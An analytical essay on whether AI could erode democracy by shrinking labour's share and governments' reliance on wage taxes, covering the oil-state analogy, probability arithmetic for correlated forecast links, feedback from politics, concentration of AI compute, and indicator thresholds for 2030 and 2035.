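AI might affect democracy less than oil has in recent decades, because AI profits go first to private companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s, when oil had no visible effect on democracy. It might instead have a larger effect, because oil states still need soldiers, police and officials, and AI might replace some of them too. The oil evidence makes it plausible that AI revenue would help existing autocracies survive, but gives much less reason to expect it to weaken rich democracies.

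It is hard to measure how responsive governments are to voters. Freedom House, which has rated countries since the early 1970s, found that rights and liberties worsened in 60 countries in 2024 and improved in 34. That was the nineteenth year of overall decline, so a further decline would again be no evidence about AI. A country can also keep free elections while its policies move away from what voters want.

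A more direct method is to compare opinion polls with what governments then do. In a 2014 paper, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed changes in US policy between 1981 and 2002. When about 80 percent of the public wanted a change, it happened within four years only about 43 percent of the time. The data are old, but researchers could repeat the count with newer polls. For forecasts across many countries, the closest fit is statistical models like those for civil war, which face the same difficulty here because sharp losses of democracy are also rare.

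### Nine percent or fifty

Suppose a forecaster gives the four links probabilities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 by 2035. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates. If the links are independent, the chance that all four come true is:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.09

The links are unlikely to be independent, because rapid progress in AI would make all of them more likely. Suppose there is an even chance of fast or slow progress. With fast progress, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and with slow progress they are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Each link still averages out at its original probability, but the chance of all four is now 26 percent:

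0.5 × (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.26

The whole chain can't be more likely than its least likely link, so its chance is at most 50 percent. It would reach 50 percent only if all the other links held whenever the least likely one did. The chance could also be below 9 percent if one link made another less likely. For example, falling wages, the second link, could make the fourth less likely by making voters angry enough to win back control of their governments.

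A forecaster can avoid the problem by estimating how likely each link is if all the earlier ones have come true. Multiplying those estimates is always correct, but people find them hard to make and may give the same 0.5 they would have given without the condition. Anyone who publishes a product of probabilities should therefore say whether each one assumes that the earlier links came true.

### What the chain leaves out

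Multiplying probabilities assumes that influence runs one way, from AI to wages to taxes to politics. But politics also affects AI, since companies can lobby against regulation and voters can demand it. Coupled-system models could represent this feedback, but GATE leaves politics out.

Suppose that AI directly reduces labour's share by 4 points by 2035. If voters push back and the loop strength is −0.3, the final loss is 3.1 points. If companies' influence dominates and the loop strength is 0.5, the final loss is 8 points. Political responses take years, so the two cases could look the same in 2030.

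We can't estimate the strength of the loop from history, because no country has yet been through the whole loop. Data on wages since 1947 come from a world in which companies needed workers and governments needed their taxes. Such data can be badly misleading, as the oil studies show. Haber and Menaldo had about 175 years of data from before governments took control of oil profits and only about 30 from afterwards, and the longer period hid what happened in the shorter one. A model of AI and politics calibrated on twentieth-century data could fail in the same way, even if it fits the data well.

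### Who owns the computers

If private companies keep the profits from AI, the influence of a few firms may matter more than the state's independence from its taxpayers. Measures of concentration would help distinguish the two. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The estimate doesn't cover every chip, and the series is less than two years long. Extending the trend in a straight line would give the five companies all of the world's capacity by early 2032, so "no change" is the safer baseline.

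A forecast should track both who owns AI chips and who uses them, because an owner can cut off a developer, but the developer decides how its models behave. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half.

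The share of AI revenue going to the largest firms would be a better guide to who profits, but big technology companies rarely report AI revenue separately. Lobbying is easier to track, since US law requires regular reports. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, roughly half a percent of what all organisations spent. These reports leave out election spending by groups such as Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors that started in 2025 with more than $100 million.

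### Readings for 2030 and 2035

The thresholds below are judgements. Most lie outside the normal variation in each series, so an ordinary boom or recession is unlikely to push a series past them. A reading between the values in the two columns counts neither for nor against the forecast.

| Measure | Latest value | Counts for the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 2025's paid tasks that AI does | No data yet | 2030: over 15%; 2035: over 40% | 2030: under 5%; 2035: under 10% |
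| US labour share | 52.8% (2026) | 2030: under 49%; 2035: under 45% | 2030: 51% or more; 2035: 49% or more |
| Ratio of wage taxes to corporate taxes, OECD average | 4.6 (2023) | 2030: under 3.5; 2035: under 2.5 | Over 4 in either year |
| US policy changes with 80% support that happen within four years | 43% (1981–2002) | 2035: at least 10 points below the 2030 figure | 2035: no more than 5 points below the 2030 figure |
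| AI computing capacity owned by the five largest owners | 71% (2025) | Over 80% in either year | 2030: under 60%; 2035: under 50% |

The count of policy changes has no threshold for 2030 because that year's figure would come from polls taken from 2022 to 2026, too early for AI to have had much effect. The 2030 figure can therefore only replace the outdated baseline. The 2035 figure would come from polls taken from 2027 to 2031. With 200 proposals in each period, chance alone would typically shift the difference by about 5 points.

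The readings matter more in combination than individually because together they show which step of the forecast failed. If AI does 40 percent of 2025's tasks and labour's share is still above 49 percent, people have found other paid work and the forecast has failed at the wage step. If labour's share drops below 45 percent while the tax ratio stays above 4, governments still depend on workers and the forecast has failed at the tax step. If governments stop responding to voters before either wages or taxes have shifted, people will have lost influence for some other reason. Concentrated ownership of computing would be one possible cause, but this forecast would still be wrong.

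Some of the answers will also come late. The OECD published its final tax figures for 2023 in December 2025, so the final figures for 2035 may not appear until the end of 2037.
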